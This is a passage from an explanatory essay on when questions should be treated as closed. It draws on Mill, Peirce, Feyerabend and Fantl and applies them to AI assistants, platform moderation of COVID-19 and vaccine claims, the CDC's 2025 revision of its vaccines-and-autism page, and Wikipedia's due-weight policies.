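A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so unless it can search the web, it has no information about which questions have opened or closed since then. Its information may be even older than the official date suggests. In *Dated Data* (2024), Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues found that models often matched older versions of documents best, partly because new collections of web pages contain many old copies. For years, websites carried advice to keep peanuts away from infants, and a model that learned from those pages could repeat it even though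 pediatricians have abandoned it.

Some classifications become outdated faster than others. In 2007 Kaveh Shojania and colleagues examined 100 systematic reviews of medical treatments and found that 23 percent needed updating within two years of publication. Laws and official guidance can change overnight, and health agencies revised their guidance repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. The evidence that humans evolved will not change much between one model and the next.

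If a model's training text ended in October 2025 and it could not search the web, its answer that vaccines do not cause autism would still be right, but its account of what the CDC's website says would be wrong. Its training text would not include the appeals court decision that threw out Judge Chen's order on fluoridation, and the model might still give 68 percent as the share of Americans who support legal same-sex marriage. An assistant should therefore search for current laws, polls, guidelines and trials, and if it can't, it should give the date of its information.

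When an assistant searches for sources, it may mistake the newest one for the best. The CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism is more recent than most of the studies on the subject, but its date doesn't make it stronger evidence. When an institution changes its position, the assistant should check whether any new research led to the change. The LEAP trial was a good reason to change the advice on peanuts, but no comparable study preceded the CDC's revision.

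## If any belief may be wrong, may any question be treated as closed?

Most geologists were once wrong about the continents, and many pediatricians were wrong about peanuts, so some of the answers experts now regard as settled are probably wrong too. *Fallibilism* is the view that any belief, however well supported, might be false. A fallibilist might conclude that an assistant should never treat a question as closed. The best-known argument for keeping questions open is in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill.

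### Why Mill opposed silencing error

Mill was arguing against anyone, whether a government or the general public, who prevents people from hearing an opinion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who silences an opinion because she is sure it is false decides the question for everybody else without letting them hear the other side. Mill calls this assuming one's own infallibility.
2. Nobody is infallible, and every age has held opinions that later ages found absurd.
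3. The silenced opinion may therefore be true, in which case people lose the chance to correct a mistake.
4. A false opinion often contains some part of the truth that the accepted view leaves out.
5. Even if the accepted view is the whole truth, people who never hear anyone challenge it will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it.
6. Eventually they forget what it means and repeat it without acting on it.
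7. Nobody should therefore silence an opinion, even if only one person in the world holds it.

Mill's most striking example for the second step is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. Mill considered him one of the wisest and gentlest rulers in history, yet Marcus persecuted Christians because he sincerely believed their religion would break up society.

One objection is that governments rely on fallible judgment when they levy taxes or go to war, so they may also rely on it when they suppress dangerous errors. Mill answered that "complete liberty of contradicting and disproving our opinion" is what justifies acting on it. The absence of criticism is much stronger evidence for a claim when critics can speak freely. As a made-up example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an accepted claim has a serious flaw, and nobody has reported one. If critics can speak freely and would report a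 real flaw 90 percent of the time, their silence lowers the chance of a flaw to (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2 percent. If critics fear for their jobs and would report it only 20 percent of the time, the chance is still about 17 percent.

Some people defend silencing an opinion by arguing that the accepted belief is too useful to question. Mill replied that the belief's usefulness is also open to dispute. For example, someone who wants to suppress doubts about vaccines because those doubts endanger children is assuming that vaccines are safe, which the doubters deny.

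The fifth and sixth steps are weaker, because they are generalizations about psychology. Most people have never heard a serious argument that the Sun goes around the Earth, yet they understand the accepted view well enough. Mill expected the number of undisputed doctrines to keep growing, and he thought that human well-being could almost be measured by how many important truths were no longer disputed. He did not want people to preserve errors for the sake of practice, but he wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents, as Socrates did by questioning people until they discovered that they couldn't defend what they believed. An assistant could do something similar by answering a question and then, if the user asks, making the best case against its own answer. Mill would have considered this second best, since he thought people should hear an argument from someone who believes it.

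### Ending an inquiry without blocking it

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that fallibilists could still stop investigating. His *Of Inquiry* (1872) describes inquiry as a struggle to escape the irritation of doubt, a struggle that begins with doubt and ends once it is gone. The mere possibility of error doesn't create this kind of doubt. That possibility applies equally to every belief, so it gives nobody a reason to investigate one before another.

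In the late 1890s Peirce added a rule he wanted on every wall of the city of philosophy: "Do not block the way of inquiry." One way to block it is to claim that a theory has reached its final form, and another is to claim that nobody can ever know the answer. An assistant that called the effect of low doses of fluoride on children's IQ unknowable would break this rule, even though it had treated the question as open.

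### What is wrong with "trust the science"?

The Austrian philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought that science had become a dogma. In *How to Defend Society Against Science* (1975), he argued that science had freed people from dogma in the 17th and 18th centuries, but that schools now taught its findings as they had once taught religious doctrine. He admitted that he first called science a religion because he was short of money and wanted to help a book sell, but said he then found excellent reasons for the claim.

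Defenders of science usually answer that it has a superior method and impressive results. Feyerabend denied that any single method exists, arguing that a rule to abandon every theory that conflicts with accepted observations would eliminate nearly all the interesting ones. He also thought that science owed many of its results to outsiders. Copernicus, for instance, took up the idea of a moving Earth from the ancient Pythagorean Philolaus. Feyerabend concluded that the state should be as separate from science as from the church, and that elected bodies made up mostly of laypeople should have the final say on projects that need scientific advice.

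Feyerabend's conclusion doesn't follow. Astronomers came to believe that the Earth moves because the idea survived tests, regardless of where Copernicus found it. Even without a single method for all of science, some methods are better than others, as the randomized trials of hormone therapy showed. Feyerabend did say that officials should overrule scientists only "when they have reason" to. The CDC's revision of its page on vaccines and autism doesn't meet even that condition.

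People can criticize the slogan "trust the science" without agreeing with Feyerabend. Science is a way of testing claims, but people who use the slogan often mean a list of conclusions, some of them poorly tested. In March 2020 the WHO announced as a "fact" that COVID-19 was not airborne. In July, 239 scientists publicly urged health authorities to recognize airborne transmission, but the WHO did not plainly use the word "airborne" until late 2021. The slogan also hides value judgments. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections closing schools would prevent, but not how much lost education was worth accepting in return. And if people treat doubt as disloyalty, a researcher who notices a mistake has a good reason to keep quiet.

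Some defenders of science share these concerns. In "Unacceptable Images", the first chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher coins the phrase "scientific faithful" for people who see science as the height of human achievement and want to protect it from every moral or political agenda.

Naomi Oreskes, the historian who counted climate papers, gave the best-known reply to the critics in *Why Trust Science?* (2019). She agrees that there is no single scientific method and that individual scientists make mistakes. In her view, people should trust a claim when it has survived criticism from many directions by a diverse community of experts. One of her examples of error is Edward Clarke, a Boston doctor who argued in 1873, based on seven patients, that higher education would damage women's fertility by using up energy their bodies needed. Mary Putnam Jacobi,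 one of the few women then in American medicine, collected data from many more women and found little support for his view. Oreskes blames such errors partly on the absence of people who would have objected.

Her reply answers much of the criticism, because on her account criticism makes scientific claims trustworthy. But it also replaces the slogan with the harder task of finding out whether a particular claim has been through this process. The WHO's March 2020 announcement had not been through it. The reply also doesn't help with the value judgments that the slogan hides.

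### Must you be able to answer every argument?

Mill thought that a person who can't refute the other side's reasons has no ground for preferring her own opinion and should suspend judgment. Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), argues that this is often wrong. The Greek philosopher Zeno, for example, argued that nothing moves. Most people can't find the flaw in his arguments, but they know that things move, so they know there is a flaw somewhere.

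Fantl counts a person as open-minded toward an argument only if she is willing to become less confident when she has spent time on it, finds every step compelling and can't locate an error. He argues that people should sometimes refuse to be open-minded in this sense:

1. People can know that some controversial claims are true.
2. If someone knows that a claim is true, she can also know that any argument against it is misleading, even before she hears it.
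3. In ordinary circumstances, nobody should be willing to lose confidence because of an argument she knows is misleading.

He thinks that amateurs have a particularly good reason to hold firm. A parent with no training in statistics would find a clever but misleading statistical argument almost as convincing as a sound one, so if she can't find a mistake, that is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

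The danger is that people who are wrong also think they know. Fantl accepts that someone who denies global warming could misuse his principle to dismiss a climate scientist, but points out that people can misapply any principle. This response defends the truth of the principle but doesn't help anyone tell when it applies. Fantl also says that if respected historians came to agree that George Washington was not the first president, people should become less confident that he was. Critics reply that someone who followed his principle could avoid losing confidence by changing the channel before the historians spoke.

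A better reason for the parent to dismiss the argument is that specialists have examined others like it and found them faulty. Mill considered this answer too, and replied that specialists can't answer an objection unless someone is free to state it. So Mill demanded too much of individuals, but he was right that somebody in the community must be able to hear and answer the objections.

An assistant needs some of Fantl's firmness. If it gave up a well-supported answer whenever it couldn't fault a user's argument, a persistent user could talk it into almost anything. It can admit that it hasn't found a flaw in the argument and explain what other evidence makes a flaw likely.

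### When one side has more power

Mill conceded that debate often makes partisans more extreme, and he expected it to benefit mainly the "calmer and more disinterested bystander". In *On John Stuart Mill*, Kitcher observes that modern political debates hardly meet the conditions Mill had in mind, and that Mill struggled to reconcile democracy with expertise. Kitcher has also argued that free discussion is just as likely to leave the public less informed as better informed. Ólafsson (2017) disputes this in *Skilled Rhetoricians, Experts, Intellectuals and Inventors*. The tobacco industry's campaign gives Kitcher's claim some support, since the companies misled the public largely by paying for more publicity than their critics could afford.

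Kitcher's most controversial example is research into whether members of a disadvantaged group are naturally less able than other people. He thinks that if people came to believe the group was less able, its members' lives would get worse, but the opposite finding would bring them little benefit. People are also inclined to accept weak evidence that the group is less able, because that conclusion fits existing prejudices. Mill valued free discussion partly because it helps people live in their own way, so Kitcher argues that Mill's principles give a reason to limit research that takes away others' freedom to live as they choose. He does not favor a legal ban, which would let supporters of the research claim that the authorities were hiding the truth.

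*Two Millian Arguments* replies with the philosopher Helen Longino's idea that open criticism within a scientific community can expose biased assumptions. Critics could then show that such research does not amount to knowledge, without restricting speech. This is a good answer for scientists who read the criticism, but many members of the public would see only the original headline. An assistant can help by describing the criticism whenever a user asks about the research.

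### Stating, ranking and forbidding

People arguing about closed questions often confuse three acts: stating an answer as true, declining to present rival answers as its equals, and forbidding dissent. Mill's argument about infallibility applies only to forbidding dissent. He wrote that people assume infallibility when they decide a question for others without letting them hear the other side, not when they merely feel sure of a doctrine. Turner (2021), in *Introduction*, reads Mill as objecting to restrictions that close off discussion indefinitely. An assistant does not forbid dissent when it tells a parent that vaccines do not cause autism and spends one sentence on the opposing claim and five on the evidence against it.

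Mill's argument about prejudice does apply to the other two acts, but only when they are done badly. An assistant that states an answer without reasons encourages users to accept it as dogma. If it also refuses to describe the rejected view when asked, a user with no other source is in much the same position as if that view were banned. Mill thought that social stigma did more than the law to suppress opinion in the England of his day, because it led people to hide their views without changing them. An assistant that scolds a parent for asking about autism could have a similar effect. It can avoid this by treating the question as reasonable and explaining the strongest arguments for the view it rejects.

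### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose an assistant can either state an answer flatly or present the question as open. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *W* the harm from stating it flatly when it is wrong, and *B* the harm from presenting the question as open when the answer is right. If the other two outcomes do no harm, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *W* for stating the answer flatly and *p* × *B* for presenting the question as open. Stating the answer flatly therefore has the lower expected harm when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *B*).

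| Harm if flat and wrong (*W*) | Harm if open and right (*B*) | State the answer flatly if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 990 | 10 | 99% |
| 99, with a reopening procedure that costs 1 | 10 | 92% |

In the last row, a regular review finds a wrong answer after two years instead of 20, so the error does only a tenth of the harm. If the assistant is 95 percent sure, a flat answer without review has an expected loss of 0.05 × 990, or 49.5, compared with 9.5 for presenting the question as open. With review, the expected loss of the flat answer falls to 0.05 × 99 + 1, or about 6, making it the better choice. Forbidding dissent has the opposite effect because errors last longer when nobody may point them out, so an authority that silences critics needs to be surer of its answer than one that lets them speak.

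The calculation leaves out honesty. If the harms are equal, an assistant following it would flatly state an answer that is 51 percent likely to be right, which would mislead users about how strong the evidence is. The assistant can say "probably" instead. Putting numbers on the harms also requires a value judgment, a problem known as inductive risk.

The probability that the MMR vaccine causes autism is far below 1 percent, and presenting the question as open can lead to cases of measles, so a flat "no" passes even the strictest test in the table. A flat statement that fluoride at 0.7 mg/L has no effect on children's IQ would probably fail that test, because the evidence doesn't rule out a small effect on millions of children.

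A reopening procedure should set a date for the next review, specify what evidence would change the answer, and let people who did not make the original decision judge the challenges. Mill praised the Catholic Church for hearing a "devil's advocate" argue against each proposed saint, but this procedure should require a new argument or new evidence before a question is reopened. It can also correct only an assistant's future answers, because the developer usually can't reach a parent who acted on a wrong answer last year.

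## What happens when platforms close a question by naming trusted sources?

YouTube's users upload hundreds of hours of video every minute, and its moderators don't have the time or expertise to weigh the evidence for every health claim. So YouTube and other platforms usually defer to a trusted source, such as a health agency or a certified fact-checker. When a post contradicts the source, the platform removes it, attaches a warning label, or *demotes* it, which means showing it to fewer people.

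Health agencies employ specialists, and users are probably better off with the World Health Organization's view of vaccines than with a technology executive's. But a platform that defers to an agency also adopts its mistakes. If the agency states a guess as firmly as a well-tested finding, moderators who defer to it will remove objections to both.

### YouTube's health sources

In 2021 a panel convened by the National Academy of Medicine, an American advisory body, proposed that credible health sources should be science-based, objective, transparent and accountable. YouTube used these principles to choose channels that it marks with an information panel and displays prominently in health searches. Accredited hospitals, medical journals and government agencies qualified because other bodies already vetted them or held them to account. From 2022, individual doctors and nurses could apply if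 they proved they were licensed. These criteria assess the speaker, not the video, so a qualifying agency keeps its place even when it publishes something false.

YouTube also removes some claims. In September 2021 it banned several, including the claim that approved vaccines cause autism. The ban applied to claims about vaccines that local health authorities and the WHO had confirmed to be safe and effective, and it worked as long as the authorities and the WHO agreed.

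### Meta's fact-checkers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, started paying outside fact-checkers in December 2016, after critics blamed Facebook for spreading false stories during the American presidential election. The fact-checkers needed certification from the International Fact-Checking Network, which requires them to be nonpartisan, disclose their funding and correct their errors. By 2024 the program included about 90 organizations working in more than 60 languages.

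A fact-checker chose a post, often one that Meta's software or users had flagged, researched it, and rated it on a scale that included "false", "partly false" and "missing context". Meta demoted posts rated "false" and covered them with a warning. Accounts that repeatedly shared such posts lost reach and advertising income. The fact-checkers could not remove anything, and Meta exempted politicians' posts.

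A label could also mislead readers about an accurate article. In November 2021 the BMJ, a British medical journal, reported a whistleblower's evidence of poor practice at a contractor that had run part of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. The fact-checker Lead Stories identified no factual error in the article but rated it "missing context", partly because opponents of vaccination were sharing it. Facebook warned people who tried to post it. The BMJ's editors complained to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, but the company left the decision to the fact-checker.

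In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking program in the United States, saying that the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". Meta replaced it with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections.

### Do fact-checkers agree with each other?

In 2018, Chloe Lim tested whether fact-checkers agree by comparing the Washington Post's Fact Checker with PolitiFact, which both rate politicians' statements. Only about one statement in ten appeared in both collections. On those, the two had a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.52, where 0 means raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 means they always agree. If each rater used two verdicts equally often, for example, this would mean they agreed 76 percent of the time. The two fact-checkers agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the middle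 of the scale.

Sian Lee and colleagues reached a more favorable result in 2023. They collected 22,349 articles by PolitiFact and Snopes and found 749 claims that both had checked. The two gave the same rating to about 70 percent of those claims. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the rating scales, only one of the 749 pairs of verdicts conflicted.

The studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Snopes mostly checks rumors, which are often plainly true or false, while politicians often use a correct number to imply something misleading. Fact-checkers therefore seem reliable when they call a specific claim false, but a rating such as "half true" depends a lot on who assigned it.

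Neither study tests Zuckerberg's complaint, because two fact-checkers with the same political bias would also agree with each other. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues examined the complaint more directly in 2024. Among 9,000 politically active Twitter users, those who had shared pro-Trump hashtags were 4.4 times as likely to have their accounts suspended as those who had shared pro-Biden hashtags. But the pro-Trump group had also shared many more links to unreliable sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged which sites were unreliable. Unequal penalties are therefore weak evidence of bias, though this study doesn't show that fact-checkers are impartial in choosing which claims to check.

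### Do warning labels work?

Cameron Martel and David Rand pooled 21 experiments involving more than 14,000 American participants. Warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 28 percent and willingness to share them by 25 percent. Among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers, belief fell by 13 percent and willingness to share by 17 percent.

When fact-checkers reach only some false posts, labeling those can make people more willing to share the others. In a 2020 experiment by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, participants who saw no labels were willing to share 30 percent of false headlines. When some false headlines had labels, participants were willing to share 16 percent of those and 36 percent of the unlabeled ones. They apparently took the absence of a label as a sign that someone had checked the story.

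Fact-checkers also can't label a misleading story that contains no false statement. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied links about vaccines that Americans saw on Facebook in early 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million views, or 0.3 percent of the total. One Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination reached nearly 55 million people. The headline was accurate, but it encouraged readers to assume that the vaccine had killed him. The researchers estimated that unflagged stories of this kind did 46 times as much to reduce people's willingness to be vaccinated as the flagged falsehoods did. The estimate extrapolates from survey experiments, but even if it is several times too high, the flagged posts had the smaller effect.

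### The origin of COVID-19

In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". Peter Daszak, who had organized it, ran a nonprofit that had funded research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. *The Lancet* did not publish his fuller disclosure of interests until June 2021. In March 2020, five virologists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". Congressional investigators later released messages showing that, weeks before the article appeared, some of the five had thought a laboratory accident quite likely. They say new evidence changed their minds.

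The virologists' best evidence was that the virus's genome showed no sign that anyone had built it from a known template. This did not rule out a laboratory leak, because an unmodified virus can also escape. Nobody had found an infected animal that could have started the outbreak, and China had not let outsiders properly inspect the laboratory's records.

On February 8, 2021, after consulting the WHO and others, Facebook began removing the claim that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". The next day, members of an international team the WHO had sent to Wuhan called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, soon said that all hypotheses remained open. In May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that both natural and laboratory origins were viable. Facebook ended the ban after 107 days, on May 26, the same day President Biden announced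 that he had ordered an intelligence review.

| Date | Who assessed the origin | More likely origin | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four American intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Natural | Low |
| August 2021 | The FBI | Laboratory | Moderate |
| February 2023 | The US Energy Department | Laboratory | Low |
| January 2025 | The CIA | Laboratory | Low |
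| June 2025 | A WHO advisory group | Natural, but a laboratory accident not excluded | None given |

An intelligence agency states low confidence when its information is fragmentary or hard to corroborate. The agencies did agree that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon. The WHO's group said it could not properly investigate the laboratory hypothesis because China had not shared the necessary information.

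Facebook's ban closed the question prematurely, because the evidence available in February 2021 did not justify such certainty. That would be true even if the virus turned out to have come from an animal. The American government has since made the same mistake in the other direction. In April 2025 the White House replaced covid.gov, which had offered information about tests and vaccines, with a page presenting the laboratory leak as the virus's "true origins". A platform that deferred to the White House would now treat the claim of a natural origin as false.

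### How does the virus spread?

In March 2020, the WHO announced that COVID-19 was not airborne and described the opposite view as misinformation. Its experts relied on a traditional rule that only particles smaller than about 5 micrometers float, while larger droplets soon fall. Aerosol physicists knew that much larger particles can stay in the air long enough for someone to inhale them. Early evidence also came from a choir rehearsal in Washington state that month, where one sick singer apparently infected 52 of the other 60 people in two and a half hours. Droplets that fall within a meter or two do not easily explain so many infections.

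YouTube's COVID-19 policy, published in May 2020, prohibited videos that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities about how the virus spreads. As written, the policy prohibited a video by a physicist warning that people could catch the virus from across a room, whether or not moderators ever enforced it that way. The harm was potentially large, because people who believed the WHO had less reason to open windows and more reason to disinfect their groceries.

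Changes in official advice on masks could also change which videos broke the rule. Until June 2020, the WHO did not recommend that healthy members of the public wear masks, so a video urging everyone to wear them contradicted its advice. Later, YouTube removed videos that said masks were useless. The evidence on masks had improved in the meantime, but by much less than the advice had changed.

### Claims that remain false

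Facebook's February 2021 announcement also covered the claims that vaccines cause autism, that they don't prevent the diseases they target, and that catching a disease is safer than being vaccinated against it. Facebook reopened the question of the virus's origin within four months, but the other three claims are still false as general statements about vaccines.

Platforms removed many other claims that later evidence did not support. In July 2020 a video in which doctors promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a cure for COVID-19 reached millions of people before Facebook, YouTube and Twitter took it down. In a large British trial, 27 percent of hospital patients who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25 percent of those who received usual care. Claims that vaccines contain microchips and that 5G phone networks cause COVID-19 were also false. People in Britain who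 believed the 5G claim set fire to dozens of phone masts. In Iran, hundreds of people died after drinking toxic methanol, some because of a rumor that alcohol prevented infection.

Platforms that deferred to health authorities were probably right about most of the claims they removed. But they got a few important ones wrong and had no routine way to find those mistakes. In April 2023 Meta's Oversight Board, an outside group that reviews the company's decisions, told Meta to reassess each of the roughly 80 COVID-19 claims it was still removing.

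The benefits of removal are also uncertain. David Broniatowski and colleagues found that Facebook removed many anti-vaccine pages and groups in late 2020 and early 2021, but overall engagement with anti-vaccine content did not fall below what earlier trends predicted. People found other pages, and some of the remaining content became more misleading.

### YouTube lets banned creators return

YouTube ended its separate COVID-19 policy in December 2024. In September 2025 a lawyer for its parent company, Alphabet, wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that YouTube would offer a way back to creators it had banned for repeatedly breaking COVID-19 and election rules it had since dropped. The lawyer also wrote that Biden administration officials had pressed the company about videos that did not break its rules, and called this pressure "unacceptable and wrong". The Supreme Court had considered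 similar complaints in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), but dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was responsible for their injuries.

In October 2025, YouTube began letting some banned creators apply for new channels at least a year after their removal. It did not restore their old videos or say that their claims had been right. A creator who suggested that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory and one who said that vaccines contain microchips could both apply, so the decision was a judgment about the penalty and is not evidence about which questions are open.

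### When the authority changes its mind

With COVID-19, the authorities were slow to correct a mistake, whereas in November 2025 the CDC replaced a well-supported answer about vaccines and autism with a worse one. CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC, made the change without input from the relevant staff (*CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*).

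The CDC justifies the revision by citing the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. It argues that no study supports the claim that the vaccines given in the first year of life do not cause autism. It also argues that the MMR studies are observational and retrospective, were often done in other countries, and don't account for children who might be especially vulnerable.

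The main studies of whole populations or large groups of children are below. A relative risk of 1 means the two groups had the same rate of diagnosis. The range in parentheses is the 95 percent margin of error.

| Study | Children | Comparison | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues, Denmark, 2002 | 537,303 | MMR against no MMR, for autism | 0.92 (0.68–1.24) |
| Jain and colleagues, United States, 2015 | 95,727 | One dose of MMR by age two, for autism in children with an autistic older sibling | 0.76 (0.49–1.18) |
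| Hviid and colleagues, Denmark, 2019 | 657,461 | MMR against no MMR, for autism | 0.93 (0.85–1.02) |
| Andersson and colleagues, Denmark, 2025 | 1,224,176 | Each extra milligram of aluminum from vaccines by age two, for any neurodevelopmental disorder | 0.93 (0.90–0.97) |

In the 2019 study, about 1 percent of the children had an autism diagnosis. The best estimate is that vaccinated children had slightly fewer diagnoses than unvaccinated children. The top of the margin of error is a 2 percent relative increase, or about two extra diagnoses for every 10,000 vaccinated children. No study could rule out a harm to one child in a million, but these results make it very unlikely that MMR explains any noticeable part of the rise in autism.

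Several of the CDC's objections also fail for particular studies. Jain's team studied American children, so a foreign vaccination schedule cannot explain their result. They also looked separately at children with an autistic older sibling, who are more likely to be autistic. The Danish studies are retrospective, but they used vaccination records made before anyone knew which children would be diagnosed, so parents' memories could not have distorted the data. The CDC correctly says that in 2012 an Institute of Medicine committee gave weight to only four of the MMR studies, but the committee concluded from those four that the evidence favored rejecting a causal link.

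The CDC's argument is stronger for the other infant vaccines, because few studies have compared children who received them with children who received none. The aluminum study mostly compared children who received more aluminum with children who received less. Its result doesn't show that aluminum protects children, since families who follow different schedules probably differ in other ways. According to Expansión's *El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (2026), the page cited a 2013 CDC study before the revision. In it, Frank DeStefano and colleagues compared 256 autistic children with 752 others and counted the *antigens*, the substances that provoke an immune response, in all the vaccines each child had received by age two. The odds of autism were almost identical at every level of exposure.

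The page also notes that autism diagnoses and the number of infant vaccines have both risen since the 1980s, but it includes the caveat that correlation doesn't prove causation. Doctors broadened the definition of autism during the same period and began looking for it more often. Manufacturers had removed the mercury-based preservative thimerosal from nearly all American childhood vaccines by 2001, but diagnoses kept rising.

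### How medical bodies and the public responded

Susan Kressly of the American Academy of Pediatrics said the CDC page now promoted "false information suggesting vaccines cause autism" (Capital News Service, *CDC website now casts doubt on vaccines and their relationship to autism*, 2025). Sean O'Leary, who chairs the academy's infectious disease committee, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that he no longer knew whether people could trust information from the CDC. An HHS spokesman replied that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link.

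In the August 2026 Annenberg survey, 55 percent of adults said the academy's statement was closer to their own view and 18 percent chose the CDC's, according to International Business Times. The rest were unsure.

A platform could not wait for such a poll. If it deferred only to the CDC, it would have to stop removing the claim that vaccines might cause autism, and it might label a pediatrician's correct statement as not evidence-based. If it deferred to both the CDC and the WHO, as YouTube's 2021 rule did, it would have no instruction for when they disagreed. A better rule would link each closed question to the studies that closed it, so a moderator could see that the CDC had changed its wording while the studies remained the same.

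### Search engines and chatbots

Little published research shows how search engines and chatbots treated the CDC's new text. Both could reasonably rank a government health agency highly, and a chatbot that searches the web may quote the revised page. To measure the page's effect on chatbot answers, researchers would need to ask the same questions with and without web search and record which sources each answer used.

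HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) describes an audit from February 2025, nine months before the CDC's revision. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek about vaccines, cancer, nutrition and other subjects. Two experts rated 30 percent of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6 percent highly problematic. These figures give a rough baseline, but they can't show whether the revision made answers worse, because developers have since replaced the models and the audit's combined results don't isolate answers about vaccines and autism.

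### Where the CDC's page stands now

The CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" on the revised page, followed by an asterisk, but disputed it in the surrounding text. Until July 2026, the page included a note explaining that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee, Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a physician. According to KFF Health News, Cassidy cast the deciding committee vote for Kennedy after Kennedy promised that the CDC would not remove statements that vaccines do not cause autism.

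In July 2026 the Trump administration needed Cassidy's support again, for Erica Schwartz, its nominee to lead the CDC. HHS changed the page, a change Cassidy called "a sign of good faith", Owermohle (2026) reports in *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC’s website on vaccines*. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that HHS replaced only the note, which now says that scientists have not identified autism's root causes and that the department will update the page as reliable evidence appears.

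Even the new note is disputed. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of more than 300 autism researchers, told Disability Scoop that scientists know a great deal about autism's causes, which are mainly genetic. A 2019 study of two million people in five countries attributed about 80 percent of the variation in autism risk to inherited genes. The note is right only in the sense that researchers can't yet say what caused autism in most individual children.

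The department's own research may not produce the promised evidence soon. It has already missed a deadline for definitive answers, and two unnamed officials said nobody had consulted career scientists at the federal health agencies, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls*.

The Senate confirmed Schwartz 51 to 44 on August 5, 2026. Shortly before the vote, Cassidy said the administration had committed to removing more misinformation from the page (Owermohle and Dillinger, 2026, *Dr. Erica Schwartz confirmed as CDC’s first official director in a year*).

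## How does Wikipedia decide which views deserve space?

Wikipedia's volunteer editors draw on many sources rather than deferring to one health agency, and they argue in public about how much weight each source deserves. Their decisions reach people who never visit the site, because AI developers train language models on its articles.

### The rules

Wikipedia's central rule on content, *neutral point of view*, requires editors to describe every significant view in reliable sources fairly and proportionately. Under the rule of *due weight*, editors give each view space according to its prominence in those sources, "not its prevalence among Wikipedia editors or the general public". An article on vaccines therefore need not give 13 percent of its space to the claim that they cause autism just because 13 percent of American adults say they do.

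In 2003, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested a test. If most experts hold a view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, the editor should be able to name prominent supporters. If only a tiny minority holds it, it doesn't belong in Wikipedia even if it is true, except perhaps in an article of its own. Wikipedia will therefore be late to recognize dissenters who turn out to be right. In 1965, for example, it would probably have given Clair Patterson's claim about lead a sentence or two.

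Wikipedia's neutrality policy warns against false balance. Editors wrote the essay *Neutrality does not mean relativism*, which cites that warning, to correct newcomers, who often assume that neutrality entitles every view to space. A guideline on fringe theories bars editors from giving undue weight to an idea with little scholarly support in an article about the mainstream view. On the neutral point of view talk page, one editor worried that allotting space strictly in proportion to support would mean deleting every article on a fringe theory. The guideline avoids this by allowing fuller treatment in an article about the theory itself, as long as the article makes clear how experts regard it.

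Another essay, *Don't "teach the controversy"*, proposes recognizing a genuine controversy by whether sources from and about the field describe one. Essays are only advice, but this one describes the usual practice well. Editors apply something close to the epistemic criterion, but they rely on specialists' published judgments of the evidence instead of their own.

Medical claims need better sources than most. Editors should rely on review articles, textbooks and statements from major expert bodies, and generally avoid single studies and newspaper reports. Under this standard, an editor could cite the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism to show what the CDC now claims, but the page would be one agency's statement against many reviews and the positions of other medical bodies.

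### Rating the sources

All these rules depend on deciding which sources are reliable. Since 2018, editors have kept a list that summarizes their past decisions.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Editors can normally use it | The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal |
| Marginally reliable | Editors disagree, or it depends on the use | National Review, Salon |
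| Generally unreliable | Editors should normally avoid it | The Daily Wire, Daily Kos |
| Deprecated | Editors may use it only in a few cases, such as for what it says about itself | Daily Mail, Occupy Democrats |
| Blacklisted | The software blocks links to it | Natural News, Breitbart News |

Wikipedia's perennial sources list covers only outlets that editors have repeatedly argued about, so an outlet missing from the list may still be reliable. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, editors deprecate a source after a public discussion, while blacklisting is mainly a defense against spam.

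A source's rating can depend on the subject and the date. Editors rate Fox News lower on politics and science than on other topics. They consider the technology site CNET generally reliable before October 2020 and generally unreliable from November 2022, when it started publishing error-filled articles written by AI.

### One dispute, step by step

Wikipedia editors first discuss a change to an article on its *talk page*. In 2020, for example, Wikipedia covered the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak mainly as misinformation, and some editors objected.

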